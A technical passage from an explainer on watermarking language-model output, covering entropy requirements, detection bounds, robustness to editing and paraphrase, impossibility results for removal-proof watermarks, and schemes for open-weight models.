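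In a test with the small model Mistral 7B, Fairoze and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to score 250 completions from each method on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages ranged from 27 to 40, and no method, including ordinary sampling, did significantly better than another. But individual scores varied widely, so the test could easily have missed a small loss.

Once the public key is published, anyone can tell marked text from unmarked, but the text is still as good as before by any standard that doesn't involve the key. Editing breaks the signature, which helps when proving where a text came from. If the signature survived editing, someone could turn a harmless answer into an offensive one and blame the provider. Christ and Gunn therefore describe a watermark with two detectors, a secret one that tolerates edits and a public one that accepts only exact copies.

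### The practical price

Fairoze and colleagues also implemented the scheme of Christ and colleagues, with λ = 16. Detection took between 10 and 10,000 seconds, because the detector tries every possible seed and its running time grows with the square of the text's length. Fairoze and colleagues' own detector, which was given the signature's starting position, took about 0.01 seconds. Generating text one bit at a time was also slower than ordinary sampling, although the code wasn't optimised.

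The text also has to be long. A passage of 1,000 tokens has 17,000 bits, and at λ = 16 the theorem guarantees detection only if the passage contains about 12,000 bits of randomness, or 12 per token. With 1 bit of randomness per token, the guarantee starts at about 145,000 tokens. The proof is cautious, and a threshold of six standard deviations would keep false positives to roughly 3 in 100,000. The average score would then pass the threshold after about 1,300 tokens, not counting the seed, compared with 83 under Aaronson's rule. More tokens are needed because most of a token's 17 bits are nearly certain and add only noise to the score. Christ and colleagues suggest encoding common tokens in fewer bits, which would reduce this noise.

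More recent work still hasn't produced a practical scheme that is proven undetectable. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme with varied answers and efficient detection, but its proof of undetectability applies to a separate, theoretical construction.

None of the company schemes described so far meets the definition. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published the exact settings of Claude's watermark. But anyone who can repeatedly get the model to the same recent text can measure which words it favours next. OpenAI's textGrain and Meta's TextSeal2 also reuse their keyed numbers when the same window of text recurs, and Mistral's Keyrings has a limited number of keyrings to draw from.

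## How much randomness does a watermark need?

If a model can give only one answer to a prompt, a watermark that preserves the model's distribution must produce that answer under every key. The text then contains no information about the key, so a detector can do no better than chance. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, concludes that distortion-free watermarking is impossible without entropy, meaning randomness in the model's output. Most text has some entropy, and the amount determines how long a text must be for a detector to recognise the watermark.

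### The limit for a single answer

The definition of the false-positive rate leads to an exact limit. If the rate is α, the detector flags any fixed text under at most a share α of keys. The model writes answer x with probability P(x), so the chance that it writes x and the detector also flags it cannot exceed either number. Adding up over all answers gives

$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;\sum_x \min\big(\alpha, P(x)\big).$$

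Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023) that a watermark can reach this limit if the detector has the model and the prompt as well as the key.

If the model can give only one answer and the false-positive rate is 1%, the detector catches 1% of marked answers. If the model can say "yes" or "no", the detector catches at most 2%. With a hundred equally likely answers, it could catch them all. For the detector to catch nearly all marked answers at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly every answer must have a probability that low or lower, which takes about 17 bits of entropy. A watermark that also identifies which of 1,024 users requested the text needs another 10 bits. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) shows that the false-positive rate must then be divided by the number of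 users.

A provider can exceed this limit only by changing the output. Huang and colleagues also let the watermarked distribution differ from the original by a total variation distance of ε. For a model with one possible answer, the best detection rate is then α + ε, where α is the false-positive rate. To detect half of its answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, the provider would have to replace 49% of them with something the model would never have written.

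### How evidence builds up over a text

A detector that has only the text and the key must add up small pieces of evidence. Under Aaronson's rule, each token of unmarked text adds 1 to the score on average. For marked text, the expected total over T tokens is at least

$$T+\left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at step t, in nats. The factor in brackets is about 0.645.

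This bound comes from *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), but the proof there establishes a slightly weaker one. It shows that a winning token with probability p scores the harmonic number of 1/p on average, which is 1.5 when p is ½. Its lower bound on this score uses −p ln p for the winning token alone, which on average is less than the entropy. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) gives the bound with the full entropy. This stronger version also holds, because the harmonic number of 1/p is at least 1 + 0.645 ln(1/p) for every p, and the average of ln(1/p) over the possible tokens is the entropy.

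To turn the bound into a length, write h for the average entropy per token. The scores of unmarked texts have a standard deviation of √T, and in a normal approximation 1% of them exceed T + 2.33√T. Half of the marked texts pass that threshold when 0.645hT equals 2.33√T, which gives

$$T=\left(\frac{2.33}{0.645\,h}\right)^2\approx\frac{13}{h^2}.$$

At 0.5 nats per token (0.72 bits), 50% detection takes at most about 52 tokens. At 0.1 nats it takes at most about 1,300.

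The length needed, T, grows with the inverse square of the entropy because the evidence is proportional to T and the noise to √T. Halving the entropy quadruples the length. A better proof wouldn't remove the square, because *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) shows that when one token dominates, the rise in Aaronson's score is of the same order as the entropy. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) found that the signal from SynthID-Text and two related watermarks also becomes stronger as entropy rises.

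### How short the text could be

Huang and colleagues proved that the best possible distortion-free watermark needs a text length that grows only as ln(1/h)/h, rather than 1/h². For example, suppose every token is a choice between a 99% word and a 1% word, which gives an entropy h of 0.056 nats. The likeliest text has no rare words, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector can flag it under only 1% of keys. Any text with a rare word is improbable enough for an ideal detector to flag it every time. Detecting 50% of watermarked texts therefore takes 67 tokens, the length at which about half of all texts contain a rare word, while Aaronson's score needs about 2,300.

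The ideal detector can do this because it has the model and the prompt, so it can compute what the model would have written under the key. Huang and colleagues also proved that, if every token had the same distribution, there would be a scheme whose detector matches that growth rate without the model, but they did not construct one.

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, look for the best scoring rule that needs only the text and the key. In unmarked text, the chosen token's number r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever probabilities the model had, so the provider can set the false-positive rate for any scoring rule. They then calculate how quickly the miss rate falls as the text gets longer, for the least favourable distribution in a given class, and choose the rule that makes it fall fastest.

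Aaronson's rule turns out not to be the best. If no token has a probability above 99%, the hardest case is the 99%/1% choice, and the best score for it is

$$\ln\left(r^{1/99}+r^{99}\right).$$

This score never exceeds ln 2, while Aaronson's has no upper limit, so a few very high values of r in unmarked text add less noise. In the same normal approximation, a 50% chance of detection takes about 1,000 tokens instead of 2,300. The provider only has to change how the detector scores words, not how the model picks them.

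Using this rule for detection requires assuming in advance how predictable the text is. Lattimore proposes a score that needs no such assumption, based on $1/\sqrt{1-r}$ with a cap, and proves that the required length is close to proportional to 1/h when every token has the same low entropy. But in brief tests on real language, this score did slightly worse than Aaronson's.

The entropy of real text is uneven, which makes a watermark harder to detect. If one token in ten is a coin toss between two words and the rest are certain, Aaronson's score needs about 2,200 tokens for 50% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. A detector given the positions of the coin tosses could ignore the other tokens, and a text of about 220 tokens would be enough. Lattimore proves that without those positions the inverse square is unavoidable in a case like this.

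A second, smaller model can supply some of that knowledge. Sander and colleagues use one to estimate the entropy at each token, and TextSeal's detector gives more weight to tokens where the entropy is higher. On text from Qwen3.5-27B, a compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters reduced the median p-value from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·². Using the 27-billion-parameter model itself reduced it to 10⁻⁸·², but took 50 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.4.

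Undetectable watermarks that tolerate edits, such as Golowich and Moitra's, have required an entropy per token that grows with the size of the vocabulary. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reduces the requirement to one bit in a constant fraction of the tokens, regardless of vocabulary size. Its main guarantee covers random replacements, not those chosen by an opponent. If every token is a coin toss between two words, an opponent who may change half of the tokens can reach at least half of all possible texts, so no watermark could survive these edits unless its detector also flagged a great deal of unmarked text.

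### How predictable models are

*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) reports that, in popular open-weight models, about 90% of next-token distributions give one token a probability above ½. *WaterMod* (2025) measured lower average entropy in school mathematics and code than in continuations of ordinary web text.

Recent training methods may have further reduced the randomness available to a watermark. Sander and colleagues describe the entropy of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful answers) as "collapsed". They mention this as a consolation, since a model whose answers hardly vary has little diversity to lose, but it also leaves less randomness for a distortion-free watermark to use. They tested TextSeal on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and detected 63.3% of its answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The answers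 averaged about 150 tokens, so their short length may explain the result as well as low entropy does. How far entropy has fallen in other model families is still unknown.

A provider could estimate the entropy of its own model's responses and measure detection separately for prompts with low and high entropy, since a single average can hide near-total failure to detect the watermark on low-entropy prompts. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) reports its results this way, estimating the entropy of the first 100 tokens from four unmarked responses to each prompt.

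Lowering the temperature also removes entropy. At a temperature of 0.5, a 90%/10% choice becomes 98.8%/1.2%, and its entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.07 nats. By the formula above, the text would have to be about 24 times as long. *MARKMYWORDS* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests for watermarks, measured this effect on book reports, stories and invented news. The table gives the number of tokens needed to detect a watermark in text from Llama-2-7B-chat at a false-positive rate of 2%. The figures are from Huang and colleagues, who reported them alongside their own method.

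| Scheme | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Aaronson's rule | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Huang and colleagues (detector has the model) | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

The red-green watermark works even at temperature 0 because adding δ to the green tokens' scores can change which token scores highest. Piet and colleagues used a δ of 5 at temperatures up to 0.7 but 2.5 at temperature 1. The smaller δ helps explain why detecting the watermark took more tokens at the highest temperature.

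These settings lower quality by at most 1%, as scored by another language model. That is a rough measure, but the result makes sense. A model's entropy can be low even when there are many good ways to write a sentence, because the temperature or the training makes the model stick to one of them. In ordinary prose, the provider can then push the model towards another wording without lowering the quality much.

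### Short answers, mathematics and code

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where each question has one right answer, Piet and colleagues found that the red-green watermark caused 5–10% more mistakes with Llama 2 and 2–7% more with Mistral, which assigned higher probability to its answers. Some other schemes did not lower accuracy. But the exam answers, like three-sentence news summaries, were too short for any detector to find the watermark.

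In longer mathematical work, a distortion-free watermark seems to do no harm. Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal with Qwen3.5-27B at a temperature of 1. The average score on three sets of mathematics problems was 70.4% with the watermark and 70.1% without it. On three tests of knowledge, it was 36.0% with the watermark and 34.9% without it. The theory predicts this result, but a detector may still miss the watermark. OpenAI's textGrain was harder to detect in mathematics than in prose.

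Code has been the hardest case since the early tests. Piet and colleagues gave 300 programming problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 1. Without a watermark, 17.5% of its programs passed. The pass rate fell to 11% with the red-green watermark and 11.5% with Aaronson's rule. The detectors recognised only 40% of the programs marked with the red-green watermark and 58% of those marked with Aaronson's rule. Aaronson's rule probably lowered the pass rate because it reuses random numbers when short sequences recur, as they often do in code. When Piet and colleagues took the numbers from a fixed list of 16 entries instead of deriving them from the preceding words, the pass rate returned to normal, but only 28% of programs had a detectable mark.

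These results came from a small model that failed most of the problems anyway. In the 2026 tests of TextSeal on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.2% without the watermark and 94.5% with it at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, the scores were 97.0% and 93.3%. On MBPP, a second set of problems, the drop was about one point. Every HumanEval program that failed only with the watermark did so because the model used Python's `List` type without importing it.

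Sander and colleagues call these minor formatting omissions. When they repeated some of their tests with other keys and random seeds, the differences were within normal variation. That is reassuring about average quality across keys, but if a provider never changes its key, its model could still keep leaving out the same line.

Watermarks that change the probabilities still damage code more. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) offered an early remedy, which was to skip low-entropy tokens when marking and detecting. *SWaRL* (2026) reports that both this method and the ordinary red-green watermark were easy to detect in most tests but significantly reduced the share of programs that worked. SWaRL instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write code that is both marked and correct. More of its programs worked than under any other watermark in the comparison.

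*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes tests in which Llama models rewrote finished programs to add Aaronson's watermark. Larger models kept more of the programs working but left weaker evidence of the watermark, and smaller models gave a better tradeoff between the two.

### What a provider can do with predictable text

The provider can keep the distribution unchanged and accept that the detector will miss many marked texts. This protects quality, but makes the detector of little use for short factual answers or small pieces of code. Anthropic warns on its help page that a very short passage may not give a reliable signal, and that the absence of a mark doesn't show that a text was written without AI.

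A detector can also require more text before reaching a verdict, which doesn't lower quality. A teacher could submit a whole term's programming exercises instead of one. But by the formula above, text with 0.05 nats per token would need up to 5,200 tokens for a 50% chance of detection. Repeated code also adds less evidence than new code of the same length, because detectors such as TextSeal's count each repeated sequence only once.

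If the provider needs reliable detection in a short, predictable text, it has to distort the output. The damage depends on whether there are good alternatives that the model rarely uses. A multiple-choice answer has none, but a program usually has many, since the names of its variables don't affect what it does. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) hides the mark in variable names and code structure. In one group of test programs, which averaged about 42 lines, these choices offered about 35 bits, twice the 17 needed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In the full test, the detector flagged no unmarked files, and all 1,750 marked files were still valid Python. A valid program can still give the wrong result, so this is weaker evidence than a test pass rate, but consistently renaming a variable is much less likely to break a program than changing words as the model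 writes it.

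## Can a watermark survive editing that keeps quality intact?

If two assumptions about the editor hold, no watermark can survive every edit that preserves a text's quality, however much distortion the provider accepts. A watermark can survive a limited number of edits, but this requires a stronger signal, a longer text or more distortion. People often confuse these two claims and conclude either that watermarks are useless or that enough engineering will make them permanent.

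### Strong and weak watermarks

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without making the output markedly worse. A weak watermark only has to withstand a specified set of changes, such as replacing up to a tenth of the words.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a quality score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1, regardless of who wrote it. An editor who starts with a watermarked answer y succeeds by producing an answer y′ that the detector doesn't flag and that scores at least as high, so Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

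Someone removing a watermark can change what the text means and still keep its quality. A student with a watermarked essay needs only another essay that would earn the same grade. Studies of paraphrasing usually set a harder task, because the rewording has to keep the meaning. In a story, for example, the watermark might lie partly in the characters' names, which a faithful paraphrase would leave unchanged.

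### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about the editor:

- The editor can judge quality, meaning that they can find the grade of any text as an answer to the prompt.
- The editor can make small random changes that have some fixed chance of not lowering the grade. Chains of such changes connect all the good texts, so that the editor could get from any one to any other without passing through a bad one.

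The editor starts with the marked text, makes random changes and rejects any that push the grade below its starting value. This is a random walk among the good texts. By a standard theorem, the chance that the walk is at any given text approaches a fixed value, wherever the walk began. One requirement is that the walk doesn't alternate in a fixed rhythm. These fixed values form the stationary distribution, and the mixing time is the number of steps the walk needs to get close to it.

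The stationary distribution depends on the kind of changes the editor makes and the lowest grade they accept, neither of which depends on the provider's key. After enough steps, the text is therefore like one written by someone who has never seen the key, and the detector flags such text with a probability of at most α, its false-positive rate. If the walk is within total variation distance ε of the stationary distribution, the text escapes detection with a probability of at least 1 − α − ε, which is 98% when α and ε are both 1%.

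Suppose a text consists of 200 choices between two equally good words, and every combination makes a good text. An editor repeatedly picks a position at random and tosses a coin to choose its word. Reaching every position takes about 1,200 tosses on average. By then, coin tosses have determined all 200 words, so none carries evidence of the key.

In the proof, the editor's lowest acceptable grade is that of the marked text, and that grade could in principle reveal something about the key. Fixing the minimum in advance, at a grade that nearly all the model's answers reach, avoids this problem. The final text is then sure to reach that minimum, but its grade may be lower than the original's.

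The theorem doesn't cover a prompt with only one good answer, such as a set of equations to be solved in a prescribed format. An editor couldn't change that answer without making it worse, but the provider couldn't have watermarked it either. A watermark needs more than one good answer to choose from, and those alternatives also let an editor move away from the marked answer.

The argument does not depend on the strength of the watermark. A provider that distorts its text heavily may force the editor to make more changes before the detector fails, but the walk still ends in the same stationary distribution. If the distortion lowers the grade of the marked text, it also lowers the standard the editor has to meet. A provider therefore cannot make its watermark survive this editing by accepting worse output.

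### Whether the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues tried such walks on news articles of about 200 tokens that Llama-2-7B generated with three different watermarks. The red-green watermark's average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below the usual threshold of 4, and the other two watermarks weakened to a similar degree. GPT-4 compared the successfully edited texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores favour the original. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, which indicates a slight loss of quality.

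The model that proposed the changes was much weaker than Llama. GPT-4 compared whole articles this model wrote on its own with watermarked ones, and preferred the watermarked article in all 40 comparisons. So the editors in this test weren't using an equally good model without a watermark. But Zhang and colleagues decided how long to continue by watching the detector's score, which an ordinary editor cannot see. Their results show that a walk can remove a watermark, but not that it gets near the stationary distribution.

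Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the assumptions more directly, using Llama-3.1-70B, three watermarks and seven kinds of change. They took two answers to the same prompt, changed one between 100 and 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two answers the changed text had come from. If the changes had removed all trace of the original, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the rest.

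This is good evidence that the walks hadn't mixed. However, a text can keep its subject and plot while losing every trace of the key, so the removal rates matter more. On average, the walks removed the watermark in 26% of cases. Volunteers compared a sample of those texts with the originals and found about 60% of them worse, so the walks removed the watermark without lowering quality in about 10% of cases.

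The averages include kinds of change that almost never worked. With the most effective kind for each watermark, the success rates after human review were 49%, 23% and 18%. Each rate is based on at most 20 reviewed texts, but they suggest that a well-informed editor would succeed considerably more than 10% of the time.

The editor's weak point was judging quality. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o that Harel-Canada and colleagues trained for the purpose, scored only 77% on F1, a measure of how well its verdicts matched those of human reviewers. Mistakes also accumulate, so if just 1% of the accepted changes do lasting damage, 63% of texts will be damaged after 100 changes. The editing could also be slow. One method of changing a whole document took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps.

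Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can turn any good text into any other while keeping every version in between good. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits would produce some muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. Good texts may therefore form separate groups, and a series of small edits that preserve quality might never leave the group where it began.

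Islands protect a watermark only if the key influences which island the model chooses. If the mark is in the wording, an editor can remove it without changing the plot. A detector that relied on the islands alone would need the key to select among roughly 100,000 of them to reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That requires about 17 bits of entropy in the plot or argument, and many short answers have far less.

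Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to make both assumptions easier to satisfy. They reason that checking a text is no harder than writing it, so a model good enough to write the answer could also grade it. They also imagine a prompt with so many arbitrary conditions that only one good answer meets them all. A model able to follow that prompt could not vary its answer to embed a watermark.

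The 2025 tests are evidence against the claim about checking. Llama-3.1-70B, which had written the texts, reached an F1 of only 67% when it was used to judge changes to them. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are trained mostly on finished writing, which contains few examples of revisions that make a draft worse. But these judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers accept that better ones could make the walks workable. As judges improve, the editor's task will probably get easier, provided that the judges keep up with the models whose text they grade.

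Better models also make it easier to avoid a watermark without removing it. *Look It Up* (2026) points out that someone who can rewrite a text well enough to remove its watermark can often generate a new, unmarked text instead.

### The limit of half the encoded bits

The theorem doesn't specify how many changes it takes to erase a watermark. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, derive a number by treating the marked output as a string of symbols and ignoring quality altogether. If each symbol comes from an alphabet of q possibilities, no detector can remain reliable once an editor may change slightly more than a share

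$$1-\frac1q$$

of them, choosing each change independently. For bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half.

To prove this for bits, suppose the editor replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. About half of the bits keep their value by luck, so only about half change. Yet the new string is random and has no connection with the key. A detector with a low false-positive rate must leave it unflagged, while a detector that is robust to changes in slightly more than half of the bits must flag it, so no detector can have both properties. In a string of 1,000 bits, the number that change is 500 give or take 16, so a detector that tolerates 550 changes would nearly always have to flag the random string.

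Accepting more false positives doesn't make the detector effective. Even if it were allowed to flag half of all random strings, it would still miss about half of the texts edited in this way.

Below the limit, detection is possible if the text is long enough. Francati and colleagues show this with a deliberately simple scheme in which the key is itself the marked string, and the detector counts how many bits still agree with it. If the editor has flipped a share s of n bits, the count exceeds chance by an average of

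$$(1-2s)\sqrt n$$

standard deviations. To reach four standard deviations takes 16 bits if nothing has changed, 64 if a quarter have changed, 1,600 at 45% and 40,000 at 49%.

Watermarked text is already partway to the limit before anyone edits it. In Christ and Gunn's scheme, which steers the text with pseudorandom codes, the text agrees with 80% of the code bits when each choice is split 70–30, but with only 51% when each is split 99–1. If a is the share of bits that disagree from the start and an editor independently flips a share s, the factor 1 − 2s becomes (1 − 2a)(1 − 2s), so editing and low entropy make each other's effects worse. When the editor flips a quarter of the bits, a detector that knew the codeword would need about 180 bits for the 70–30 text and 160,000 for the 99–1 text. Christ and Gunn's detector needs far more, because the codeword is different for every answer.

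Unlike the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, this limit requires no judge of quality and no connected set of good texts. But it applies only to independent changes, and it counts changes to encoded symbols rather than visible damage. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula puts the limit at 99.999% of tokens, which rules out almost nothing, because randomly replacing that many tokens would turn an essay into nonsense. The limit matters more when a barely noticeable change affects many hidden bits at once. In one example, Francati and colleagues found that an ordinary edit changed about 48% of a picture's hidden bits but left it looking the same.

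### Paying for resistance to limited edits

A cap on the number of edits limits how far the random walk can go, so neither impossibility result applies below its threshold. Researchers usually state the cap as an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For example, Golowich and Moitra's scheme provably tolerates a constant fraction of such edits in text with very high entropy.

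A proof of this kind may have very little practical value. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* proves a theorem about an undetectable watermark with an adjustable parameter α. The watermark survives edits to a fraction of the text of about α⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms, if the text has more than 8α bits of entropy per bit of length. At α = 0.1, that means about one edit in ten million, in text with more than 80% of the maximum possible entropy. The detector's running time is the security parameter λ raised to a power that grows like 1/α⁴. The theorem shows that such a watermark can exist, but nobody could use it at these settings.

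Practical schemes resist much more editing, though without a comparable guarantee. Their resistance depends heavily on how many preceding tokens are in each token's window, because changing one token also spoils the evidence from later tokens whose windows include it. If a share s of the evidence remains, the text must be about 1/s² times as long for detection to be equally reliable. The table assumes that the editor replaces tokens at random.

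| Preceding tokens in the window | Evidence left after 10% replaced | Evidence left after 25% replaced | Text needed after 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% | 1.8 times as long |
| 1 | 81% | 56% | 3.2 times as long |
| 3 | 66% | 32% | 10 times as long |

A shorter window lets the watermark be detected in less text, but the same window recurs more often, which makes the text less varied. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes the extreme case, a red-green watermark called Unigram. It uses the same green list at every position, so replacing one token doesn't affect the evidence from any other, but it also favours the same words in everything the model writes.

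A provider can also strengthen the signal by distorting each answer more. In open text, where all tokens are equally likely, raising the red-green watermark's δ from 2 to 5 increases the share of green tokens from 88% to 99%, and detection takes about 40% less text. The gain is much larger when the model chooses between two tokens with chances of 99% and 1%, where the average text needed for z = 4 falls from about 14,000 tokens to 180. Even if an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens, about 560 are enough with a one-token window.

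But at δ = 5 the unlikely word appears 15.5% of the time on average, instead of 1%. If that word is a mistake, the watermark adds about 145 mistakes per 1,000 such choices, compared with 13 at δ = 2. The trade-off between watermark strength and text quality is worst in predictable text, where the watermark is weakest.

### Recent measurements

OpenAI's textGrain is fairly typical in how quickly word substitutions weaken it. Its detection rate in 400-token passages fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. More recent schemes have improved on such results without making the text worse. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) had AI agents design and test watermarks. The agents submitted 52 schemes, and the researchers chose two, ConcordMark and RotationFirst, for a separate test on new prompts.

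The table gives results for English answers from Qwen3.8-27B. Detection rates are at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column shows how far Self-BLEU moved from its value for unwatermarked answers, so a lower figure means less loss of variety.

| Scheme | Unedited | Words deleted | Synonyms substituted | Paraphrased | Change in Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule | 95% | 4% | 5% | 61% | 18% |
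| SynthID-Text | 97% | 6% | 7% | 68% | 8.5% |
| TextSeal | 97% | 7% | 8% | 70% | 7.5% |
| ConcordMark | 98% | 20% | 25% | 83% | 3.3% |
| RotationFirst | 86% | 25% | 16% | 57% | 0.7% |

ConcordMark is more robust than the three older schemes and also keeps more variety, so some of what those schemes lost was avoidable. Part of its advantage comes from a detector that runs a language model, as TextSeal's does here. Without the language model, ConcordMark still recognised 74% of the paraphrased texts. RotationFirst keeps nearly all the variety but recognises fewer paraphrases than any other scheme in the table. Choosing between ConcordMark and RotationFirst still means trading robustness for variety, but the trade-off is less severe than before.

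The marks survive paraphrasing better than deletions, probably because a paraphrase leaves some phrases whole, whereas scattered deletions break nearly every window. Scattered edits also tend to damage the text. *MarkTune* reports that detection falls steadily as the share of edited tokens rises from 2% to 50%, but it warns that random edits can substantially harm fluency and meaning. The low figures for deletion are therefore weaker evidence than the paraphrasing figures about edits that preserve quality.

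Some of the agents' methods make the window more likely to survive editing. One groups related words, so that swapping a word for another in its group leaves the window unchanged, but this slightly lowers quality. Another starts with a window of one token and lengthens it only when the same window has already occurred. This keeps most of the robustness of short windows while reducing repeats.

A detector can also look robust because it flags too much text. A false-positive rate that holds on average over keys may be far higher for the key a provider uses. The GPT-6 Astra agents therefore made their detectors strict enough to keep the promised rate for at least 95% of keys, for any given collection of human texts. Gloaguen and colleagues calculate that a looser calibration, which merely passed their tests, would have raised detection after paraphrasing by 13 to 15 percentage points. Protecting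 people from false accusations therefore makes a watermark harder to detect after editing.

A watermark also survives editing better when each token carries more evidence of it, and this doesn't necessarily require distortion. *TTMark* (2026) marks pairs of tokens while preserving the distribution of each pair. After a language model had edited 30% of each passage, the method detected 12 to 19 percentage points more of the texts than the corresponding single-token schemes, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Summaries and translations scored about the same as without a watermark. One drawback is the extra computation the detector needs to search for the most plausible alignment between the edited text and the mark.

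However, a watermark that is easy to detect in unedited text doesn't always survive editing. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) examines a distortion-free scheme that divides the vocabulary into segments. Moderately increasing the number of segments made the watermark easier to detect, but also easier to destroy by changing tokens.

### Marking the meaning

The schemes above all depend on exact words, which a paraphrase is meant to change. Semantic watermarks tie the mark to meaning instead, so a reworded sentence still gives the detector roughly the same information. *SAMark* (2026) filters whole sentences as the model writes them. It had the highest detection rates in most of the paper's tests, and its lead grew as the rewriting became heavier. A language model judged the marked text to be no worse than unmarked text, but such judges have missed damage that human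 readers noticed.

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports another scheme that remained highly detectable after edits to half of the words. It also held up best among the methods compared when the text was translated through German or French. After paraphrasing, which method came first at a 1% false-positive rate depended on whether the researchers set the detector's threshold with human writing or with unmarked text from the same model.

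Semantic watermarks make removal harder for someone who has to preserve what a text says, such as a journalist reusing a factual summary. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues still applies to these watermarks, because a student who needs only an equally good essay can change its argument as well as its wording.

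## Does the answer change when the model's weights are public?

Once a provider publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it can no longer rely on the watermarks that harm quality least. Aaronson's rule and similar schemes leave the model's probabilities alone and use a key to compute the random numbers for sampling. But anyone who downloads the model controls the sampling code and can change it to use ordinary random numbers, which gives them the original model with no watermark and no loss of quality. They can also remove the red-green watermark by leaving out the step that adds δ. The provider therefore has to put the signal in the weights.

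### Why the probabilities have to change

The weights determine the probability of each next token, and the user's software picks one using random numbers unrelated to the key. The text can therefore contain evidence of the key only if the released model's probabilities differ from the original's.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, give the exact relationship for a provider that keeps the original model private and compares the two. Write q for the marked model's probability of a token and p for the original's, and score the token ln(q/p). The average score of a token written by the marked model is then

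$$\sum q\,\ln\frac{q}{p},$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models at that step. If the probabilities haven't changed, every token scores zero.

In tests, the detector flagged 94.8% of 64-token texts from a watermarked version of Llama-2-7B and none of 500 texts from the original. The total variation distance between the two models' distributions over such texts must therefore be at least about 0.95.

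A distortion-free scheme on a company's own servers also changes the distribution this much under any one key, but the changes cancel when averaged over keys. Public weights could in principle achieve the same cancellation if the network computed textGrain's tilts from the preceding tokens, so that half of the possible keys would make "grey" more likely and half "overcast". But a network learns such a rule only approximately, and nothing guarantees that its errors cancel. The provider also cannot change the key after release or draw a new one for each request, so every copy of the model keeps the same biases permanently.

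### A secret change to the last layer

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) presents the first scheme with a proof that users cannot easily remove the watermark. The scheme changes only the biases in the model's last layer. A bias is a fixed number that the model adds to a token's score in every context. The provider draws a random number for each token from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, adds it to that token's bias, and keeps the list of numbers as the key.

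At ε = 0.5, the odds between any two tokens typically change by a factor of about two. If one token has a 99% chance and the other 1%, the unlikely token's chance rises to about 1.3% on average over keys, compared with 2.3% for the red-green watermark at δ = 2. But the change for a given pair is the same every time the two tokens compete, and for about one pair in 40, it raises the odds of the wrong token at least fourfold.

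If the provider has a suspect model's weights, it subtracts the original biases from the model's biases and checks whether the differences correlate with the key. If it has only a text, it adds up the key's number for each distinct token in the text. These numbers average zero in unmarked text, but tokens with positive numbers appear more often in marked text, so the total grows with the number of distinct tokens.

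The unremovability theorem concerns an adversary who has the marked biases and wants to remove the mark while staying close to the original biases. The adversary doesn't know which biases the provider raised. Formally, the adversary's best guess for each original bias is the marked value, with an error that follows the same bell curve as the key.

Adding the watermark moves the list of biases a distance of about ε√n, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. To remove it, the adversary has to move the biases back towards their original values, but only about 1/√n of the length of a move chosen without the key is in that direction. Christ and colleagues prove that removal therefore requires a move of the order of εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 57 times as far as the provider moved the biases, ignoring constant factors.

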